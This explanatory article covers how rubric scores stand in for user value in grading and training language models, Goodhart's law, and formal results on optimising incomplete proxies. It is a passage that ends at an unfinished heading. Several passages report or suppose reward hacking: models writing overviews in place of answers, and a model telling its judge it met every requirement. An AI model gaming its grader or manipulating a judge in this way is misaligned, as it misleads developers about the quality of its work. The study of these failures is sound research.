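# How scoring rubrics stand in for user value, and how AI models exploit what they leave out

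## What a rubric is and how AI developers use one

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and AI developers now use them to grade the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer that a program could check. A rubric splits the vague question "is this a good answer?" into narrower ones, such as whether the answer names the right drug or stays under a page. A simple rule then combines the results into one score.

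The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for user value, which is harder to measure. User value is how good the answer is for the person who asked, in every respect that matters to that person. No list of criteria covers every respect. An omitted quality is one that matters to the user but that no criterion measures, so it can get worse without the score changing. This is a minor problem while the score only describes answers, but it matters much more once developers select answers, or train models, for a high score.

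### Scoring an answer

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) took real questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had a language model write a checklist for each. One user asked how dyspraxia, a disorder of coordination, affects incident command in the fire service. The checklist for this question had five items, each with a weight of up to 100. The table shows shortened versions of the items and the results for two invented answers. Answer A is thorough but long, and it wanders off the subject. Answer B is short and tidy but mentions only one effect.

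| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how dyspraxia affects incident command | 100 | yes | yes |
| Has a logical flow | 90 | yes | yes |
| Covers several effects | 80 | yes | no |
| Contains nothing irrelevant | 75 | no | yes |
| Is concise | 75 | no | yes |
| Score | 420 in all | 270/420 = 0.64 | 340/420 = 0.81 |

Answer B scores clearly higher, but a fire officer with dyspraxia might not prefer it. None of the five items covers accuracy, so a fluent, concise answer full of invented symptoms could score a perfect 1.0 unless the grader interprets the first item as requiring accuracy.

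The arithmetic is the standard formula, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write as a weighted share of the criteria met:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. Some developers score each criterion on a scale instead. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that the formula assumes criteria contribute independently and linearly, so success on one offsets failure on another at a fixed rate. There are other ways to combine criteria, including leaving that step to the grader.

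The grader, or judge, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. A person can do this, but when there are many answers to grade, the judge is usually another language model. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test set of 1,100 legal and financial tasks, compared model judges with human experts on 101 of those tasks. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two graders always agree. The two best model judges reached about 0.60 with the experts, and the experts reached 0.59 with each other. These models therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but the experts' limited agreement suggests that the criteria were less objective than intended.

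PRBench also has criteria for faults. Its experts gave every criterion a nonzero whole-number weight between −10 and +10, with negative weights for things a good answer should not contain, such as a discussion of an irrelevant section of the tax code. A fault reduces the top of the fraction by the size of its weight, while the bottom counts only positive weights. Suppose the fire-service checklist had a sixth criterion, "makes a false claim about dyspraxia", with a weight of −100. The fluent fabrication's score would drop from 1.0 to 320/420, or 0.76, which is still higher than Answer A's score would be even if everything in Answer A were true.

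An answer with few merits and many faults can score below zero. Akyürek and colleagues allow negative scores for single answers but raise a model's average to zero if it is negative. Negative criteria are easy to mark the wrong way round, because "met" means the answer has the fault. *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of machine-written rubrics, therefore includes an example in its instructions to the judge. When an answer correctly warns that smoking is harmful, the criterion "fails to give the user accurate information" is not met.

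Gunjal and colleagues use no negative weights. They phrase criteria about faults positively ("The response avoids misinformation") and give them a weight of 0.9, against 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. Positive phrasing adds the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it does shift averages over many prompts. A blank answer avoids misinformation, so it earns credit under the positive phrasing and nothing under the negative one. The phrasing matters less than whether a criterion is presence-based, rewarding an answer for containing something, or absence-based, penalising errors or unwanted content.

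### One rubric for everything, or one for each prompt

A developer can apply the same few criteria to every answer. In UltraFeedback, a scheme from 2023, a judge rates each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, and the score is the average. Alternatively, a developer can write a new rubric for each prompt, as in PRBench, which has between 10 and 30 criteria per task, with a median of 16 in finance and 17 in law. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls rubrics with a few separately scored dimensions "analytic" and rubrics made of minimal yes/no checks "atomic". General rubrics are often analytic, and rubrics for single prompts are often atomic.

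General rubrics are easy to write, and a word like "helpfulness" applies to many prompts, but the judge has to work out what helpfulness requires in each case. To test how much this matters, Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on a fixed list of generic criteria (is the response concise, does it contain correct information) and others on lists of 7 to 20 items that a stronger model had written for each prompt, using a reference answer. The model trained on the generic list did worse. They attribute this to generic criteria missing what a particular prompt requires and the common mistakes in answering it.

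A rubric for one prompt has a different weakness, since its writer may not think of everything. Akyürek and colleagues told their experts that the criteria should together "cover all aspects of a perfect response", and had other experts review the result. The reviewers agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, but that figure doesn't measure whether any criteria were missing.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes general principles and prompt-specific rubrics as the same object at different stages. General principles are a probability distribution over possible criteria before the prompt is known. The prompt narrows that distribution, and the rubric a developer uses is usually a single sample from it, though many others would have been just as reasonable. On this view, a model that exploits its rubric has overfitted to that sample,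 like a student who has studied only one past exam.

### From grading to training

Grading models by rubric emerged gradually, as developers wrote more detailed instructions for model judges until the instructions became checklists. Cameron Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, finds no single paper to credit with the idea. Training on written criteria started in safety work. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used general principles to produce feedback for training, and OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards (2024) turned written rules directly into rewards.

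In 2025 developers began training models with rubrics for the general quality of answers, which they had previously used for grading. That May OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations for which, by Chen and colleagues' count, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, or just under ten per conversation. HealthBench was only a test, but it came when developers were looking for something to train on. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, was working well in mathematics and programming because a program can check the result. For open-ended questions developers mostly relied on reward models, which are networks that learn to predict which of two answers people prefer. Reward models tend to pick up on superficial features such as length and formatting.

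Two papers in July 2025 used rubrics instead. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 scientific ones. Their best variant scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's direct ratings from 1 to 10. This result should be read with caution because HealthBench is itself a rubric test, and the same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied both the training rewards and the final grades. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is smaller but more convincing.

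Viswanathan and colleagues built checklists for 130,000 instructions and trained the instruction-tuned version of the same model on them. Of the methods they tried, only this one improved the model on all five benchmarks. But on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a fixed competitor's, training with one of the reward models scored higher, at 44.8% against 36.2% for checklists. The approach spread quickly, and a year later Shan and Shao tabulated nineteen methods.

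### Three ways a score exerts pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly developers select or train for a high score. In its mildest form, the model stays unchanged and writes several answers, a judge scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Pressure increases with the number of answers. Chen and colleagues describe a version for programmers that uses rubric scores to pick the best of several proposed code changes without running the code.

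Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common algorithm for this, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the judge scores each. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

Gunjal and colleagues used groups of sixteen answers. Only differences within a group count, so a criterion that all sixteen answers meet has no effect on that step of training. A quality the rubric omits never has a direct effect, and rises or falls only to the extent that it correlates with something the rubric measures. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying far from the original model, which limits how much training can change it. Viswanathan and colleagues instead used direct preference optimisation (DPO). They sampled two answers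 per prompt, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

People also add pressure when they compare several versions of a model on a rubric benchmark and release the top scorer. This is best-of-several selection applied to whole models instead of answers. Each choice exerts little pressure because there are only a few candidates, but developers choose again with every release. Benchmark results can also influence training between releases. Akyürek and colleagues group their criteria by the skill required, and suggest using the groups in which a model does badly to guide its further training.

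### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means raising the score while moving away from what the score was meant to measure. Viswanathan and colleagues suspected it in their early experiments, when models trained on checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. To counter this, they added the same criterion to every checklist, with the full weight of 100, requiring the answer to address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a fitting tone.

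Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is hackable if there are two ways of behaving such that the proxy ranks one higher and the true objective ranks the other higher. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is not hackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. Their rule of thumb is that omissions are harmless as long as everything left out matters less in total than any one thing left in. A five-item rubric for medical advice is unlikely to meet that condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell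 proved in 2020 that, under certain assumptions, optimising a proxy that omits some features can drive true value arbitrarily low.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking differently, as occurring when the optimised model does worse by the true objective than the model it started from. The difference affects how to interpret experiments. If training improves a model's answers for a while and then makes them worse, though still better than at the start, the model is not reward hacking by this definition, even though its developer should have stopped training earlier.

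The general principle behind this is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he wrote of monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together.

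Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law and the only unavoidable one. A score is partly quality and partly error, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. The judge is likely to have overrated the best-scoring of sixteen answers. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, then on average half of the winner's lead in score over a typical answer comes from quality. Selection still improves quality, but by less than the gap in scores.

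In extremal Goodhart, optimisation produces cases so extreme that the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary answers, those that meet more criteria may well be better. But a model trained until it meets nearly all the criteria may write answers unlike any that the people who wrote the rubric had in mind, with a sentence for every conceivable criterion.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a score and a goal are correlated only because of a third factor. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long. Training a model for length then makes its answers longer but no better. Similarly, a rubric criterion that rewards stating one's assumptions may correlate with accuracy because careful writers state their assumptions and are also accurate. Training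 on that criterion could then teach a model to state assumptions without being careful.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that has its own goals and deliberately manipulates the measure. For instance, a model might end its answer with a confident statement, in effect addressed to the judge, that it has met every requirement. The 2022 paper left out this variant because its models were too weak for such strategies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulation of the judge as a standard class of reward hacking and names rubric grading among its typical settings.

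The agent need not start out hostile. Manheim and Garrabrant include under this heading the "cobra effect", named after a (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The breeders had no reason to farm snakes until the bounty gave them one, and a model that learns to chase its rubric during training is in a similar position.

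## Theory: what is lost when value is reduced to a few scores

A rubric score discards information about an answer even if nobody uses the score to select answers or train a model. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes a state of the world by n features, all of which affect its true value, and a proxy that depends on only k of them. Similarly, a chatbot's answer has L qualities that matter to the user, and a rubric turns them into K scores and then into one number. Information is lost when the rubric's author chooses the criteria, when the judge grades the answer on each one, and when the formula adds up the scores.

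### From an answer to a number

If answers have sixteen qualities and the rubric measures four, no later step can recover how the answers differ in the other twelve. Neth calls such a score a subset proxy. He describes two other simplifications that are common in rubrics. A rubric writer who doesn't know how much each quality matters may add them up with equal weights. A criterion may also measure something, such as the number of sources cited, that users don't care about in itself but that tends to accompany something they do care about.

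The judge then reduces each measured quality to a yes or no, or to a few levels. Suppose clarity follows a bell curve across answers and the judge passes the clearer half. The yes/no result has a correlation of 0.80 (the square root of 2/π) with clarity, so it keeps much of the information. If 95% of answers pass, the correlation falls to 0.47, because the result only separates the least clear 5% from the rest.

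Finer scales lose less information in theory, but people may not use them consistently. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) had experts score about 300 machine-written product ideas on six dimensions, with four or five levels each. The experts shared a rubric, but their agreement was often close to zero on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For ideas about language technology, it ranged from −0.23 on user need to 0.48 on market size. The experts agreed more about which ideas were above average, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because two people who each picked half the ideas at random would score about 0.33 on the overlap measure used. Still, some of the detail that coarse grading discards was probably never reliable.

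Adding up the results discards more information. Ten yes/no criteria can produce 1,024 patterns of results but, with equal weights, only eleven totals. A score of 7 can come from 120 different patterns. One answer with that score may fail three criteria on style, while another may fail those on accuracy, safety and relevance.

*ReviewGrounder* (2026), a system for writing reviews of scientific papers, uses a judge to grade each review from 0 to 2 on seven desirable dimensions and from −2 to 0 on an eighth, false or contradictory claims. Adding the scores reduces 6,561 possible combinations to 17 totals. A review with full marks on the seven desirable dimensions but severely false claims gets 12 points out of 14, the same as an accurate review that gets 0 on one desirable dimension and full marks on the other six. *ReviewGrounder* keeps the eight separate scores for diagnosis, but ranking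 reviews by the total treats these two as equal.

### Why a short rubric can look nearly complete

How much the missing qualities matter depends on whether good qualities tend to occur together. Suppose each of the L qualities has variance 1 across answers, and every pair has correlation r. User value is the sum of all L, and the score is the sum of K of them, graded perfectly. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances, so

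variance of value = L(1 + (L−1)r)

variance of score = K(1 + (K−1)r)

Each measured quality has covariance 1 with itself and r with each of the other L−1 qualities. The covariance between score and value is therefore K(1 + (L−1)r). Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

correlation = √[ K(1 + (L−1)r) / (L(1 + (K−1)r)) ]

For an answer with sixteen qualities, the formula gives these correlations:

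| Qualities measured | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 4 of 16 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

A rubric that scores four of the sixteen qualities that make up value has a correlation of only 0.50 with value when the qualities are unrelated. The correlation rises to 0.92 when each pair of qualities correlates at 0.5, because the four scored qualities are then good evidence about the other twelve. Audits of existing rubrics examine how strongly real criteria correlate.

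This makes short rubrics easy to validate. The usual test, according to *ExecRubrics*, is preference accuracy, which is how often the answer that people preferred gets the higher score. If score and value follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.92 means that they rank 87% of pairs of answers the same way, compared with 67% for a correlation of 0.50. A rubric that measured fourteen of sixteen unrelated qualities would get about the same result, 88%, so a developer who saw 87% might wrongly conclude that the short rubric covered nearly everything. The two rubrics would behave very differently under optimisation, but a test on ordinary answers can't distinguish them.

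*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found that short rubrics did well in practice too. About 1,000 people in 19 countries rated and wrote criteria for answers to contested questions, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. The full rubrics had about 15 criteria per question, and a condensed version kept at most four. When people ranked new answers, the full rubrics matched the crowd's order on 75% of pairs and the condensed ones on 76%. Dropping most of the criteria therefore didn't measurably reduce agreement with the crowd, but the test was narrow because all the new answers to a question were versions of the same original. The condensing also removed conflicting criteria.

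How well a rubric correlates with user value depends on the answers in the test as well as on the rubric. *Correlated Proxies* defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true objective on the behaviour of some starting model. In one of its examples, a traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow among human drivers. When everyone drives normally, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times, so speed looks like a good proxy. Training the cars to maximise speed broke the correlation, and total commuting time was longer than under normal driving. The paper also proves that a suitable penalty for straying from the starting behaviour guarantees some improvement, and that a stronger initial correlation allows a weaker penalty. A good validation result is therefore mainly useful for a model that stays close to the one that wrote the test answers.

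### Choosing the best of 100 answers

The correlation between score and value also determines how much a user gains from seeing the highest-scoring of 100 answers to a prompt. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If score and value are jointly normal, the expected gain in value is 2.51 standard deviations times their correlation. With a four-item rubric, the user therefore gains 1.25 standard deviations of value when the qualities are unrelated and 2.31 when each pair correlates at 0.5, compared with 2.51 for a perfect measure of value.

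When the qualities are uncorrelated (r = 0), the winning answer is average in the twelve that the rubric ignores. When they correlate at r = 0.5, each measured quality rises by 1.98 standard deviations and each omitted one by 1.59. In this model, selection lowers an omitted quality only if that quality correlates negatively with the score, which can happen when qualities compete for limited space.

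The calculation assumes that all 100 answers come from the distribution on which the correlation was 0.50 or 0.92, and that the bell curves still hold for the best answer in a hundred. The first assumption is roughly true when selecting answers from an unchanged model, but not when training the model, because training is meant to change the distribution.

Where the assumptions hold, a short rubric can be the sensible choice. Neth points out that measuring true value takes resources, and is worthwhile only if using the proxy would lose more than those resources are worth. In this example, the four-item rubric loses 0.20 standard deviations of value at r = 0.5 and about 1.25 at r = 0. A developer who would need physicians to assess the other twelve qualities might reasonably accept the 0.20 loss.

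### The case for a simple sum, and against it

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, compared experts with simple sums of predictors at tasks such as predicting students' grades. In each of five examples, a sum with equal weights predicted better than the average expert. At the University of Oregon, an equal-weight sum of test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty's later ratings of graduate students. The correlation for the admissions committee's own ratings was 0.19, based on only 23 students. Weights fitted statistically to half the students also did worse than equal weights, with a correlation of 0.38 when applied to the other half.

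Dawes explained this by saying that people are good at choosing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall severity ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but the separate features they had recorded did. Rubrics divide the work in the same way, with a judge checking the items and arithmetic combining the results.

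The exact weights often matter little. If X and Y are unrelated qualities with equal variance, the scores 2X + Y and X + 2Y have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.93. In tests with language models, *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent improvement from changing the weights and aggregation method while keeping the criteria and the judge's decisions fixed.

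*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) argues for better weights, citing cases in which equal weights put the worse answer first. In one case, an answer that explained both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours lost to a less informative answer whose recommendation was counted three times because it satisfied three overlapping criteria. Equal weights can still rank most answers well while getting particular pairs wrong. Such mistakes matter more in training, where a model can learn to produce whatever the rubric counts more than once.

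The applicants in Oregon had not changed themselves to suit the formula, so the success of equal weights there is little evidence of how they would work for a model that trains on its score. The result also depends on the qualities not being negatively correlated. If X and Y correlate at −0.5, the correlation between 2X + Y and X + 2Y drops to 0.50, and the choice of weights matters a great deal.

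Adding up a few scores also takes little work and is easy to explain. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues object that a single overall rating comes without reasons, whereas separate criteria show a developer what to fix. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, sees a drawback to this kind of clarity. Large institutions need measures that people with little shared background can use, so they strip out whatever depends on context. He gives the example of the hide, an old English measure of land that meant enough to support a family. Judging a hide took local knowledge of soil and weather, which a distant official didn't have. An acre is much easier to administer, but an acre of desert counts the same as an acre of fertile valley.

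Value capture, in Nguyen's sense, happens when people with rich or still-developing values encounter a simplified version of them, often a number, and let it dominate their decisions. People can use a number without this happening. Someone who counts steps to get healthier, and checks after a few months whether it is working, remains in control of the proxy. A development team that keeps reading its model's answers and revising its rubric is in a similar position.

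Capture can also leave people's stated values unchanged. Nguyen imagines an academic who still claims to care about truth but judges each article by its citations. Developers could likewise keep saying their goal is helpfulness while deciding every release by rubric score. It would then be hard for them to notice a falling correlation between score and value, because they would be looking only at the score.

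### Users who want different things

The model so far has treated user value as one sum that is the same for everyone. Suppose instead that one user cares twice as much about thoroughness as about brevity, and another the reverse. If the two qualities were uncorrelated, a score that weighted them equally would correlate at 0.95 with each user's own verdict, which is a good compromise. But thorough answers tend to be long. If thoroughness and brevity correlate at −0.8, the two users' verdicts are uncorrelated, and the equal-weight score correlates with each at only 0.71. When users disagree about direction, with one preferring longer answers and another shorter ones, any nonzero weight on length helps one at the other's expense.

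Averaging can hide such conflicts. In their full rubrics, Hitzig and colleagues weighted each criterion largely by its average rating on a scale from −10 to +10. If half the raters strongly want something and the other half want just as strongly to avoid it, the average is zero, the same as for something nobody cares about. On a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted relevant Islamic context and others wanted no religious commentary. The rubric scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of pairs but predicted individual raters' choices only a little over 60% of the time. Part of that gap comes from noise in individual rankings, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that when preferences split, any single score reflects a particular compromise.

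It is hard to say how much users differ in practice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between answers written to reflect different values. Someone grieving, for instance, might or might not want comfort that draws on faith. Preferences varied widely within every country. The English answers of 21 language models clustered around secular and individualist values and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model included none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that put security first. Better weights can't help a user whose preferred answer is not among the candidates. However, the survey's answers were written to bring out these differences, so the results don't show how much the differences matter when answers also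 vary in accuracy or clarity.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, report even larger differences. They ranked models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. On average, a user's ranking had a correlation of 0.43 with the overall ranking under one rating method and 0.04 under another. They conclude that overall rankings fail most users, but much of the apparent disagreement could be noise. Some users had cast only 25 votes, spread over as many as 20 models, and the two methods gave very different results from the same votes.

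A larger study, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people. Participants differed consistently in how they weighed several features, especially length, and those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight. Yet information about the individual improved predictions of that person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of people in general. The median participant had six conversations, too few to estimate individual weights well, so the small gain doesn't show that people want the same things. The study also gives a reason not to rely on users to list the criteria, because features the survey had never asked about, such as length and formatting, predicted ratings at least as well as text measures of the qualities it had asked about.

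Experts' past scores proved more useful than the rubric alone. When Hirota and colleagues gave a model judge examples of one expert's earlier scores, it usually predicted that expert's other scores better than a judge given examples from other experts. The experts therefore disagreed partly because each applied their own standard. A judge with only the rubric was close to chance on many dimensions, which suggests that the written criteria left out much of the experts' standards.

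### What no reading of the answer can reveal

Developers can add a criterion for a quality once they notice the rubric omits it, but no criterion applied to the text can measure the part of user value that depends on what happens after the user reads the answer. The same finished essay may suit an editor on a deadline but leave a student who needed the practice no better at writing. If half the variation in value comes from such circumstances, even a perfect assessment of the text would correlate with value at 0.71 at most.

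Reliance is a similar case, since the harm from a wrong answer depends on whether the user checks it. Users' own impressions are an uncertain guide here. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people rely on chatbots when searching for information, found that participants' perceptions of the questions, such as their confidence, did not always match their accuracy. The studies of user differences have the same limitation, because they recorded people's preferences when reading an answer, not how well it served them later.

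Dawes faced this problem in graduate admissions, where the outcome he cared about, a fulfilled professional life, would take at least 20 years to observe. He recommended adding up plausible predictors anyway, arguing that there was no reason to expect experts to do better in the long term. This is a fair argument for using a sum to choose between applicants. In training, though, a model can change until the predictors no longer predict the outcome, and if that outcome takes years to appear, developers may not find out until long after release.

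## Theory: what optimisation does to qualities the score omits

Picking the best-scoring of several finished answers lowers a quality the score omits only if that quality correlates negatively with the score. Training can create such a correlation. Answers have limited length and readers have limited attention, so once a model has run out of easy ways to raise its score, it can still raise it by devoting less of both to whatever the score ignores. The harm depends on how far the ignored qualities can fall and on when training stops.

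### Qualities that share a budget

Neth's model, in which the score depends on only some of the features that matter, comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), whose version also has a budget. Value rises with each of L qualities, but so does cost, and only states within the budget are possible. Each quality also has a lower bound. The proxy rises with J of the qualities and does not depend on the rest. The paper's only assumption about how optimisation proceeds is that the proxy approaches the highest level the budget allows.

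Under their Theorem 1, if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted quality is at its lower bound there. To see why, suppose the score ignores warmth and optimisation settled on an answer that still had some warmth to lose. Making the answer slightly colder would leave the score unchanged and free a little of the budget. Using that on a measured quality, such as the number of facts covered, would raise the score, which contradicts the assumption that optimisation had finished.

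This doesn't yet show that anyone is worse off, since the gains in measured qualities may outweigh the losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the question with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose that none can fall below 0 and that each starts at 4, so the starting state is worth 16. The outcome then depends on how many attributes the proxy adds up:

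| Attributes measured | Each measured one ends at | Each omitted one ends at | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.77 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5 | none omitted | 20 |

In this example, optimising two of the four attributes does harm, but optimising three does good, even though the fourth falls to zero. Longer rubrics are better here, and a rubric can be worth using even if it is incomplete.

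With two attributes measured, value rises before it falls. The starting state uses only 64 of the 100 units. If optimisation uses up the other 36 first, the measured attributes reach 5.83 while the omitted ones stay at 4, and value rises to 19.7. After that, raising the measured attributes requires lowering the omitted ones. By the time the measured ones reach 7, the omitted ones are down to 1 and value is back to 16. The last step, from 7 to 7.07, raises the proxy by 1% and lowers value by 1.9.

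Optimisation against a rubric made of yes/no criteria may never reach that last step. Suppose an answer passes each of two criteria once the quality reaches 6. Passing both uses 72 units, which leaves enough for the omitted qualities to stay at 3.74 each, for a total value of 19.5. Theorem 1 no longer applies, because it assumes that more of a measured quality always raises the score. Once both criteria are passed, reducing the omitted qualities no longer raises the score, but preserving them doesn't raise it either. Graded scales and criteria that reward each additional item are closer to the theorem's assumption.

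### When one omission is enough for ruin

The damage in this example is limited because the omitted attributes can't fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main result, Theorem 2, covers cases where they can fall much further. It requires that, for every level of value u, the states that are within budget and worth at least u form a compact set, meaning one that includes its edges and doesn't stretch endlessly in any direction. So anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually runs out of budget or falls below u. Lower bounds on attributes don't count towards this condition.

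Compactness holds if and only if every incomplete proxy is potentially ruinous. A proxy is potentially ruinous if, for any level of value, however low, and any quality the proxy omits, optimising the proxy will eventually bring value to that level or below, provided the quality's lower bound is low enough.

The proof uses the same exchange as before. Compactness guarantees that among all the states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score. If the omitted quality can still fall from there, lowering it and using the freed resources to raise a measured quality gives a higher score, so the new state must be worth less than u. Optimisation eventually exceeds the highest score possible for states worth at least u, so it ends in a state worth less than u.

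An exponential budget can illustrate this. The squared budget can't, because the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing a quality below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. In this example there are four qualities, and the sum of their exponentials (e raised to the power of each) can be at most 4. Value is again the sum of the qualities, and the proxy is the sum of three of them. All four start at 0, which uses the whole budget and gives a value of 0.

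| Lower bound of the omitted quality | Sum of the three measured ones at the end | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.57 | −0.43 |
| −5 | 0.86 | −4.1 |
| −20 | 0.86 | −19.1 |

The three measured qualities can gain at most 0.863 in total. Letting the omitted quality fall from −5 to −20 frees less than 0.2% of the budget and adds 0.005 to the score. Optimisation still lowers the omitted quality for this small gain, because the score doesn't measure it.

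The example is harsh in one respect, because it starts from the best possible state. If all four qualities start at −1 instead, for a value of −4, the same optimisation raises the value when the omitted quality can't fall below −1. It lowers the value slightly when the lower bound is −5 and far more when it is −20.

Measuring more qualities helps too. With every lower bound at −20, user value ends at −58.6 when the rubric measures one quality, −38.6 when it measures two and −19.1 when it measures three. But a rubric that covers three-quarters of what matters still ends in a large loss, so the number of criteria is a poor guide to safety. How bad the omitted quality can get matters more. Dull prose does limited harm because the reader can still extract the facts, whereas a wrong drug dose can do severe harm.

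### Neth's objections and his alternative

Neth argues that compactness doesn't identify the cases in which proxies fail. In his example, a person's value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20. The proxy measures only happiness, so optimising it leaves happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0. Total value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the person started at 3 and 3, but rises slightly from 4 if they started at 2 and 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Theorem 2 establishes only that there would be harm if the lower bounds were low enough, and they may not be.

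Compactness also excludes every measure of value that has a minimum. If nothing can be worth less than zero, then every state within budget is worth at least zero, and those states stretch downwards without limit. Yet proxies can still fail when value has a minimum. When Neth compresses value in his example into the range from 0 to 1, optimising happiness still leads to the same corner, far from the best state. This objection matters for chatbots because a user can ignore a useless answer, which limits much of the harm, though not the harm from a dangerous answer that the user believes.

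He proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance requires that in every state with the highest possible value, at least one omitted quality is above its lower bound. If so, optimising the proxy can't reach any of those states, because by Theorem 1 it leaves all the omitted qualities at their lower bounds. Actual Balance requires that some omitted quality is currently above its lower bound, and that every possible state with that quality at its lower bound is worse than the present state. Optimising the proxy then leads to a worse state than doing nothing.

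Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be. In the squared-budget example with two attributes measured, value falls from 16 to 14.1, yet the condition fails because the other three attributes could still total 17.3 with only one omitted attribute at zero. Optimisation drives all the omitted attributes down together, so it is enough that every state with all of them at their lower bounds is worse than the present one. It is therefore useful for a rubric's author to ask how good an answer could be with none of the omitted qualities.

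Neth also defines two measures of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the best possible value minus the value reached by optimising the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the present value minus that same value. In the squared-budget example, measuring two attributes gives an ideal loss of 5.9 and an actual loss of 1.9. Measuring three gives an ideal loss of 2.7 and an actual loss of −1.3, which is a gain. Ideal loss is relevant to a developer deciding whether to pay for better measurement, and actual loss to one deciding whether to train on the rubric at all.

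These results all describe where optimisation ends up. As Neth acknowledges, they don't show how quickly it gets there, and real training runs stop after a limited number of steps.

### A complete rubric with the wrong weights

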